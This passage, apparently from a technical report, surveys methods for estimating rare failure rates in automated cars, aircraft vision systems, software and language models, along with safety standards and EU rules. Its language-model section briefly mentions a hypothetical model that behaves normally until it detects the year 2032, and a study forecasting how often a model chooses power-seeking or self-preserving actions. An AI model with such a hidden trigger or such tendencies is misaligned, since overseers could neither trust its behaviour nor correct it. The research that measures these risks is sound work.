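O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated automated car on a 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. Five other vehicles shared the road, each controlled by a neural network trained to imitate drivers in government traffic videos. The runs varied in the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and in 404 numbers that determined how the other vehicles drove. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

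They report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. Combined with a simulator that runs faster than real time, they estimate a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over testing on real roads. For a car guided mainly by laser sensors, they also compared the estimated probabilities with a much larger plain simulation. The figures below are dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors:

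| Threshold | Plain simulation, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The estimates agree fairly well, although the one for 0.19 is about 2.5 standard errors below the larger simulation's. But the 100,000 runs don't include the 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000) that the method used to learn its sampling distribution. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error at the strictest threshold would have been about 4.6 instead of 8.9, so importance sampling was slower for this car once learning is included.

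Importance sampling did better for a second car that used camera images, for which each simulation took about 15 times as long. Learning the sampling distribution took only 20,000 runs, and at the strictest threshold the final 50,000 runs gave a standard error less than half that of 50,000 plain runs. However, the importance-sampling estimates were lower than the plain ones at every threshold, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, and there was no larger simulation to check either set against. The difference could be due to chance, but the estimates would also be too low if the sampling distribution neglected some kinds of failure.

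None of these comparisons shows that the probabilities are right for real roads. The real data affected the estimates only through the traffic model, and O'Kelly and colleagues checked the estimates only against plain simulation on the same simulator. They note that the probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is. The speed-up over road testing measures how quickly the computer simulates miles, and does not show that a simulated mile is as dangerous as a real one.

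### Estimating a probability from 999 runs

Bayesian safety validation reduces the number of runs further by learning a map of where the system fails. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. The simulated images varied in approach angle and distance to the runway. An image counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway.

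The map is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested points from results nearby and indicates how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the method chooses three new tests:

- one where the map is most uncertain, with a preference for conditions that are likely in use
- one near the predicted boundary between passes and failures
- one drawn from the predicted failures in proportion to how often they occur in use

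After the last round, the method predicts a pass or a failure at each of 250,000 points on a grid, then adds up the profile's probability at the points where it predicts failure. This is a form of importance sampling, but these predictions replace almost all of the simulations.

The network failed in 571 of 999 runs (57%), but the estimated failure probability was only 0.58%, because most of the tests were in conditions that the profile makes rare. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in as many runs. The most likely failure had a likelihood of 0.02. This is a density per degree and nautical mile, so measuring distance in kilometres would change it to about 0.011 but leave the failure probability at 0.58%.

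Moss and colleagues also tried the method on three mathematical problems with known answers, and each estimate was within 1% of the true probability. This is strong evidence that the method works with two variables. It would be much harder to use for a street scene, because a grid with 500 points per axis has 250,000 points in two dimensions but about 16 million billion in six. They suggest replacing the grid with adaptive sampling for larger problems.

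The 0.58% is the chance that the network misses the runway in one image drawn from the profile, not the risk per landing. An aircraft takes many images on each approach, and consecutive images are so similar that a failure in one probably means failures in the next few. A team would have to simulate whole approaches to find out how many landings are affected.

Moss and colleagues say their method is supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They acknowledge that the probability largely depends on the profile they assumed and that flight data would make it more realistic. They also propose flying some of the safer test cases to check whether the simulator's images give the same results as real ones.

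### Errors in the tail of the profile

The tail of a profile, which covers unusual conditions, matters most for rare failures. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that assumption, a hypothetical detector that failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees would fail on 0.13% of approaches. If the true standard deviation were 0.6, it would fail on 0.62%, so a 20% wider spread would make the failure nearly five times as common.

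Twenty recorded approaches wouldn't be enough to reliably tell the two curves apart. A thousand would be, but only if real angles follow a bell curve. Under the narrower curve, only one or two of those thousand approaches would be above 4.5 degrees, so we would still mostly be assuming the shape of the tail. Such angles could be much more common than a bell curve fitted to ordinary landings suggests if pilots sometimes have to approach steeply over a hill or in a strong wind.

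Some profiles leave out parts of the tail. In O'Kelly and colleagues' simulations, every vehicle started at between 10 and 20 metres per second (36 to 72 km/h). The profile therefore gave zero probability to a run that started with a broken-down car stopped in the lane ahead, or with a driver arriving at 110 km/h. If such situations caused most real accidents, even a perfect estimate of the failure probability under this profile could be far from the probability on real roads.

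The simulator's mistakes affect the other factor, P(failure | class). On the test track in California, Fremont and colleagues found that 62.5% of the runs they expected to be unsafe were unsafe, and so was one of the 15 they expected to be safe. If the same rates applied to the braking class, a simulated failure rate of 30% would correspond to about 23% on the road. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the profile, which produced a range from 0.6 to 15 failures a day. A team with limited time would often learn more from better traffic data than from a better simulator.

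### Rare outputs of language models

A language model's failure can be rare because few people send the request that triggers it. It can also be rare because the model's output is partly random, and only one in thousands of answers to a common request goes wrong.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem. The model's answers involve no randomness, because it always produces the token (a word or part of a word) to which it assigns the highest probability. Wu and Hilton specify the distribution of inputs exactly, then ask how often the model will produce a particular token that is too rare to appear in a random sample.

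Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often small models output a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare token, then weights the results to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores it gives each token, and extends that distribution to the region where the rare token would score highest. They found that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both methods beat plain sampling.

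*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting for tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion with a relative error of 10% would take about 100 billion inputs with plain sampling. The paper tests a method that works with the network's internal activations instead of searching through text.

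These studies are useful for comparing methods because the profile is known with certainty. Chatbot developers lack that certainty. Hilton's (2025) talk *Low probability estimation*, about experiments on models with one to four layers, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimate based on this year's requests could correctly put the failure probability close to zero but would be useless in 2032.

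### Forecasting from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how often a large commercial model will misbehave from a sample in which it hasn't yet done so. A request that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. The method uses this probability, called the request's elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by asking for many answers to the same request, or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

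The highest elicitation probability in a sample rises as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that the rise tends to follow a regular pattern. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the probability will be 10⁻², or 1%, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the riskiest of 100,000. The method fits this kind of curve to the ten riskiest requests in the sample and extends it.

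To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used up to 1,000 requests to predict results for larger numbers, mostly between 10,000 and 90,000. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a standard curve to all the requests. The errors are average errors in powers of ten, converted into factors:

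| Forecast | Typical error of the method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen risk level | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | Factor of 20 | Factor of about 300 |

The probabilities in that row are mostly tiny, so an average error by a factor of 50 can still be small in absolute terms, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But if that percentage and the average factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method gave too low a figure in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they could lead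 a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled full answers. Their predictions of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. In another test, they predicted how often different instructions to the model would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. These predictions were typically off by a factor of 11. The questions were also multiple-choice, and the model might act differently in open-ended work.

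The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single request is very risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. So a developer can't dismiss a failure just because repeating the failing request usually gives a harmless answer.

These forecasts all assume that the requests a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times the number of requests in the sample, whereas a popular model receives billions a day.

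The sample also consisted entirely of requests for dangerous instructions, so the results are closer to P(failure | class) than to the probability of a failure in ordinary use. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 such requests gets a harmful answer, and that a service receives a billion requests a day. If one request in a million asks for dangerous instructions, the service receives 1,000 of them a day and gives a harmful answer about once every ten days. If one request in 10,000 does, the service gives about ten harmful answers a day. A developer can't use the forecasting method to find out which of these rates is right.

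Other researchers are trying to make these estimates with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues focus on rare answers, which they say current safety evaluations neglect, rather than on rare requests. A forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, suggests altering a model so that failures are common, measuring them, and extrapolating to the original. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the alteration is weakened in equal steps, the next step should give 0.01%. The post warns that this regular decline may not hold in other settings. Developers could check it by extrapolating to a rate that is still high enough to measure directly.

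### Counting failures in real traffic

Developers whose model is already in use can look at real requests instead of guessing at much of its profile. Jones and colleagues suggest building samples from earlier usage or a small trial release, and tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in service. Developers can also use the logs to estimate both factors for a known failure class.

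Suppose, for example, that an automatic detector searches ten million requests to the model that failed on double negatives, and flags 40,000 as containing one. People read 400 of the flagged requests and find that 300 really do, which suggests about 30,000 in total. The detector will also have missed some, so people read 2,000 unflagged requests and find two more, which suggests about 10,000 among all the unflagged requests. Together, the two estimates come to about 40,000 requests, or 0.4% of traffic.

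The two missed requests cause most of the uncertainty. Finding two in 2,000 is compatible with anything from about 1,200 to 36,000 missed requests in the whole log. A developer who counted only flagged requests would overlook this uncertainty. Reading more requests at random would narrow the range slowly. It usually works better to read more of the unflagged requests that the detector rated as almost suspicious enough to flag, and to weight each one by how often requests with that rating occur, as in importance sampling.

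The engineer also needs to measure the failure rate on real members of the class. The model failed 60% of her 60 test questions, but she wrote them herself and they all concerned a landlord's records. If people check the model's answers to the 300 real double negatives and find 90 wrong, the rate in traffic is 30%. The class then causes about 12,000 wrong answers in ten million requests, half as many as the test questions implied.

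This kind of count reflects only the use recorded in the log. If users notice that the model misunderstands double negatives and start rephrasing their questions, the class will become rarer even though nobody has fixed the model. It may become common again when new users arrive, or when another company connects the model to legal contracts full of phrases such as "not unreasonably withheld".

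## How much operation shows that failures are rare, and do rare ones add up?

If a system runs for a million hours without failing, engineers can be fairly confident that it fails no more than about three times per million hours, but they can't claim a much lower rate. Operation alone therefore can't show that a failure rate is extremely low. It reveals the common faults first, and data on ordinary software suggest that the faults left after long use together cause few failures. Whether the same is true of automated cars depends on how many different rare failures there are.

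### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

where e is about 2.718. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is

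*p* ≤ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if a chatbot gives harmless answers to 3,000 requests drawn at random from its traffic, its rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For a system that runs continuously, *T* hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/*T* failures per hour. The bound rises to 4.7/*T* with one failure and 6.3/*T* with two.

The rule applies to a failure class only if engineers count encounters with that class. Suppose again that a car meets the braking class once in 100,000 km. A million kilometres without a late brake then include only about ten encounters, so the car could still be failing in up to 26% of them. (For such small numbers, 3/*n* is slightly too high.)

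*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) expresses the same limit as a forecast. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *T* hours without a failure, the chance that the program survives another *t* hours is *T* / (*T* + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000.

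### Can testing demonstrate one failure in a billion hours?

A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, although Littlewood and Strigini note that it excluded software faults. A critical system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

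By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times as strict, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure, and they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

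Testing can take far less time for systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. This could help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with flight control software that already handles ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that checking each answer can take longer than producing it.

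Butler and Finelli extrapolated from repaired faults using data from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, reported in *Software reliability*, in which the logarithm of a program's failure rate fell almost in a straight line as errors were corrected. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after one repair and 0.0008 after six. If the line continued, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault that had to be repaired ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

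Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Say three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But if it actually fails once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Separately written versions can fail together because some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

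A developer's good record adds some confidence, but less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding in the next. After ten successes, the chance that the next system misses its target is still about 8%.

In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, so the crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had run on more than 8.7 million flights with no other failure of this type. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 divided by the number of flights, so this record shows only that such failures happen on fewer than about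 one flight in 1.8 million.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion is hard to avoid, because failure-free operation can show so little and better statistics won't change that. Some such systems may well still meet the requirement, but anyone who says so must rely partly on other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof about the code.

### How much has a robotaxi fleet demonstrated?

The numbers are less extreme for cars, because human drivers fail much more often than airliners. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative random error in a count is inversely proportional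 to the count's square root.

Waymo is now close to the smaller figure. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since the end of March. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

But *Data*, a newspaper article on crash rates in Phoenix, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Even if that were the only death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 4.7 divided by the distance, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. The article's count covers only June 2025 to May 2026, and any earlier deaths would raise the bound. One could reasonably argue for excluding the motorcyclist's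 death because it was not a failure of the Waymo car, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude deaths that human drivers didn't cause, which would lower the human rate.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries, which are more common. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that Waymo had 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Clubic reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Chance could have kept Waymo's count low, but even if the expected number were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

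Waymo calculated these results itself, including the human benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered only about 50 million miles, and in Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did.

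These figures apply only to the places and software that produced them. Auto.cz notes that the comparison starts in 2019, leaves out motorways and comes from areas with almost no snow. Waymo has changed its software many times since 2019, and a change can introduce a new fault. If only the latest 50 million miles represent the current software, even a record with no deaths would give an upper bound of six deaths per 100 million miles. The motorway exclusion matters too, because Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle roadworks, and safe miles on city streets could not have shown whether the cars had that problem.

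A system can also have a good average safety record and still have a bad failure class. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman criticises aggregate safety dashboards as public relations material that can play down edge cases. The figures do show whether the cars injure fewer people overall, which is arguably the more important question, but engineers can't use them to judge whether a particular fault is rare enough to leave alone.

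### The case for leaving rare faults alone

The best evidence that most rare faults do little harm comes from IBM. In a 1984 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Adams studied whether customers should install repairs for faults that hadn't yet caused them trouble. He modelled each fault as causing problems at random, at its own rate, and found that these rates varied enormously. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

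An invented program with 300 faults shows what such a spread means in practice:

| Number of faults | Each causes a failure once in | Failures a year from the whole group | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 years | 1.2 | 75% |
| 194 | 500 years | 0.39 | 24% |
| 100 | 5,000 years | 0.02 | 1% |

Repairing the six most common faults prevents three quarters of the failures, while repairing the 100 rarest prevents about 1%. Adams also found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which users ran into early in the software's life.

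Repairs can also introduce new faults. Suppose a customer will use the program for five years. Repairing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years prevents an average of 0.001 failures in that time. If one repair in 100 introduces a fault that causes a single failure in those five years, installing the repair adds an average of 0.01 failures, ten times as many as it prevents. Adams concluded that once code has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should usually wait until a fault causes a problem before installing its repair.

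This is a strong argument for customers, but a company with 10,000 of them would see that same 5,000-year fault about twice a year, so it may still want to have a repair ready. Adams also counted problems rather than harm, and waiting for the first failure is a poor policy if that failure could kill someone. His data include only faults that had caused at least one failure, so there may have been many more that were too rare for any customer to encounter.

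The same pattern explains why testing becomes less productive over time. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds common faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less.

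### Judging tests by the reliability they deliver

If a few faults cause most failures, the number of faults a team finds is a poor measure of its testing. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, 1998) proposes a better measure, which is how reliable the program is after developers have repaired everything the tests revealed.

Suppose that a program has five faults that each cause a failure once in 1,000 hours, and 95 that each do so once in a million hours. Together they cause about 5.1 failures in 1,000 hours. One team searches for odd combinations of inputs and finds 60 of the rare faults but none of the common ones. Another team draws its tests from the operational profile and finds only the five common faults. After repairs, the results are:

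| Team | Faults repaired | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0 | 5,095 |
| Odd combinations | 60 | 5,035 |
| Operational profile | 5 | 95 |

The second team repaired a twelfth as many faults but made the program more than 50 times as reliable. Frankl and colleagues found cases in which each kind of testing was better, so following the profile isn't always best. In this example, once the five common faults are gone, the rest are so rare that ordinary use would take a very long time to reveal them, and a deliberate search would do more good.

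Developers can also value a failure class by how much its repair improves delivered reliability. The effect is large if generalising one odd failing test reveals a class that users meet every day, but tiny if the class is as rare as the test looked.

### A limit on what the remaining faults can do

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive an upper limit on how often a program will fail after long use, even if nobody knows how rare its remaining faults are. They reason that a common fault will almost certainly have been found and repaired by then, while a rare one adds little to the failure rate even if it is still there.

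Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate *r* per hour and that developers repair it after its first failure. The chance that it is still in the program after *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

*r* × e^(−*rT*)

For a million hours of use, this gives:

| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per billion hours |
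|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |
| 1 billion hours | 99.9% | 1 |

The worst fault is neither the most common nor the rarest. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the contribution is largest when *r* = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*). No fault can contribute more than that, so *N* faults can't contribute more than

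*N* / (e*T*)

With 100 faults and a million hours, the limit is about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours, or one in 27,000 hours.

This limit is weaker than the one the rule of three gives for a million hours without failure, about one failure in 330,000 hours. But Bishop and Bloomfield's limit applies even if the program has failed, and developers can calculate it before release if they can estimate the number of faults. It limits the average outcome, though, and is not a 95% bound, so an individual program could do worse.

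The limit is usually pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if all its faults have exactly the most harmful rate. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the expected failure rate is about a quarter of the limit. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

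The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The operational profile stays the same, so each fault keeps its rate.
- Somebody notices the first failure from each fault, and developers repair the fault immediately.
- Repairing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others.

In some cases, we can predict how much the limit rises when these assumptions fail. If developers need five failures to diagnose each fault, the limit becomes five times as high. If some kinds of input become up to ten times as common, it can rise tenfold. But if users start to send inputs that nobody sent before, the earlier hours provide no evidence about faults that only those inputs trigger. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, deals with a related problem, in which the mix of demands during testing differs from the mix in use.

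Silent failures are more serious, because a fault that nobody notices stays in the program however often it causes failures. The Pentium, for instance, gave wrong division results without warning. The last assumption is harder to justify for neural networks, because retraining a network to repair one fault can also change its behaviour on other inputs.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several sets of data. In an experiment with a stable profile and 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, and the one far below it came from a faulty repair. Software for a telephone exchange sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than predicted, but did worse when customers installed it at new sites with different patterns of use. These results support the theory, but less strongly than true forecasts would, because the experiment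 used a count of faults that developers would not have had in advance, and for the telephone exchange Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 50% more faults than were known.

### When rare failures add up

Koopman argues that automated vehicles face a "heavy tail" of rare situations. Each is unlikely, but there are so many that the total risk is too large to ignore. Suppose a car has 1,000 failure classes and meets each one once in 100 million km. A driver who covers 20,000 km a year would meet a particular class once in 5,000 years, about as rarely as the rarest third of the faults in Adams's data caused failures. But the driver would meet some class every 100,000 km, or once in five years.

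This arithmetic is correct, but with only 1,000 classes the problem would not last. If a fleet drove 100 million km and engineers repaired each class after its first failure, about 368 classes would remain. The fleet would then meet a failure from one of them every 272,000 km, which is Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case. After a billion km, which would take less than three years at a million km a day, probably none would be left.

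Now suppose there are a million classes, and a car meets each one once in 100 *billion* km. The total rate starts out the same, at one encounter every 100,000 km. But a billion kilometres of driving would reveal only about 1% of the classes, so repairing those would reduce the failure rate by only about 1%. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit is still true but useless here, because it allows a failure every 2,700 km. They acknowledge that testing and repair would never improve a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults.

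The two arguments therefore agree about the mathematics and differ about how many rare failures there are. What matters is whether the number of classes grows faster than their frequency falls. The table shows three invented cases, each starting with ten classes that the fleet meets once in a million kilometres:

| Each class occurs once in | Same number at each level | Ten times as many at each level | Twenty times as many at each level |
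|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 10 classes | 10 classes | 10 classes |
| 10 million km | 10 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes |
| 100 million km | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | 4,000 classes |
| 1 billion km | 10 classes | 10,000 classes | 80,000 classes |
| Failures left after repairing the two most common levels | 1% | 50% | 80% |

If the number stays the same, the rare classes hardly matter and Adams's advice is sound. If it grows tenfold at each level, each level causes as many failures as the one before. If it grows faster still, most failures come from classes that engineers have never seen.

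The evidence from ordinary software favours the first column. Adams found that a few common faults caused most problems. In the program whose failure rate Butler and Finelli extrapolated, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter on average, so the remaining faults together caused about a third as many failures as the one just repaired. That is a very light tail, although only a handful of faults were observed in each program in the experiment.

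Open roads may be different. Koopman points out that ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a car should do. At a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go, even if someone is resting a hand on the pole, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. The number of such combinations is enormous, and new ones keep appearing. This makes a heavy tail plausible, but Koopman supports it with examples rather than counts, and many situations don't always mean many faults. For example, one repair to how the car recognises people in yellow could cover people in raincoats, road workers and many other cases.

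A team can get some evidence about its own system by checking how many of its failures belong to classes it has seen before. Suppose that 100 failures fall into 40 classes, 25 of which appeared only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next failure will belong to a new class is the number of classes seen once divided by the number of failures, which here is 25%. This assumes that nothing has been repaired in the meantime. If the estimate stays high as the fleet drives further, the tail is probably heavy.

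The result depends on how the team groups its failures. If it splits one fault across many classes, as stack hashing often did, that fault will look like a long tail of rare failures.

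## How should one decide which rare failures to fix?

Engineers should compare the harm a failure class is likely to do with the effort needed to prevent it. If the failure could kill someone, they should also assume that it matters until they have evidence that it is rare. Current rules for automated vehicles work roughly this way. They allow some rare failures to remain, but require the manufacturer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rules are less helpful when a team has to choose which of several failures to fix, especially if it hardly knows how often one of them will occur.

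### What do the safety standards allow?

ISO 21448 is an international standard that covers dangerous behaviour in cars when nothing in them is broken. ISO (2022) describes its aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", such as a gap in the specification or a sensor that performs badly in some conditions. Engineers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, circumstances that can set off hazardous behaviour. In the braking example, these include low light and a pedestrian who appears at short range. Rahmani and colleagues regard edge cases as examples of triggering conditions.

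A known failure can stay in the car if its risk is low enough, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has a clause on acceptance criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards body ASAM, is stricter if taken literally. It says the manufacturer needs to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones, so rarity could excuse only the failures nobody has found yet.

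*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains that an acceptance criterion leads to a testing requirement. The criterion sets how much residual risk is tolerable, and a "validation target" sets how many hours or representative miles of testing would show that the car meets it. For example, if the criterion is one death in 10 million hours, the rule of three gives a target of 30 million hours without a death. It is less clear how far the standard requires such numbers. Putze (2023) made this the central question of a talk, *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, and adjusted the standard's risk terms to answer it.

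UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough (a "safety case"). The standard sets no maximum failure rate. A manufacturer can accept a rare failure, but it has to give reasons that an independent assessor can check.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" failures in EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for driverless vehicles on fixed routes, in defined areas and in car parks. Such a vehicle must cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in the conditions it is built for. Critical scenarios include edge cases, such as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a scenario just because it is improbable, and would have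 to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

The regulation's main list of 35 definitions doesn't include "reasonably foreseeable", so the term's meaning is open to argument. But test values for critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in databases, so "we have never seen this on the road" is a weak defence. It's also hard to call a failure unforeseeable once a simulation has produced it, although a manufacturer could still argue that the simulated situation is absurd.

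For some scenarios, the regulation sets a fixed requirement that doesn't depend on frequency. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. In the braking example, the car was travelling at 43.7 km/h and the pedestrian appeared 11.2 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 6.5 m to lose 20 km/h, which leaves 4.7 m, or about 0.39 seconds, before the brakes must engage. The invented oracle allowed half a second, so a run that it passed could still break the EU rule. The manufacturer may depart from the listed values only if it documents its reasons, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports this with operational data.

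The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must make this comparison for the whole system and for each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose an automated car hits a person lying on an unlit road in 20% of encounters, and human drivers do so in 30%. The car passes the comparison for this scenario, so the manufacturer may leave this rare and often fatal failure unfixed. If human drivers hit the person in only 10% of encounters, the car fails the comparison even if it is much safer than they are overall.

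The result depends on how broadly the manufacturer defines the scenario. If it tests "pedestrians on the road at night" as one scenario, good results with people standing could hide bad results with people lying down. With a tested description of the failure class, an approval authority can ask for a separate comparison for that class.

The regulation suggests one death in 10 million hours of operation as a possible overall criterion, based on European accident data, but manufacturers may propose a different one if they can justify it. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a day at an average of 25 km/h operates for 14.6 million hours a year, so the suggested criterion would allow about 1.5 deaths a year. The fleet would need about two years without a death to show by operation alone that it meets this criterion, so manufacturers also have to rely on simulation, track tests and safety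 analysis.

The regulation treats the residual risk as acceptable when the vehicle enters service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must monitor accidents and other incidents and update vehicles if necessary.

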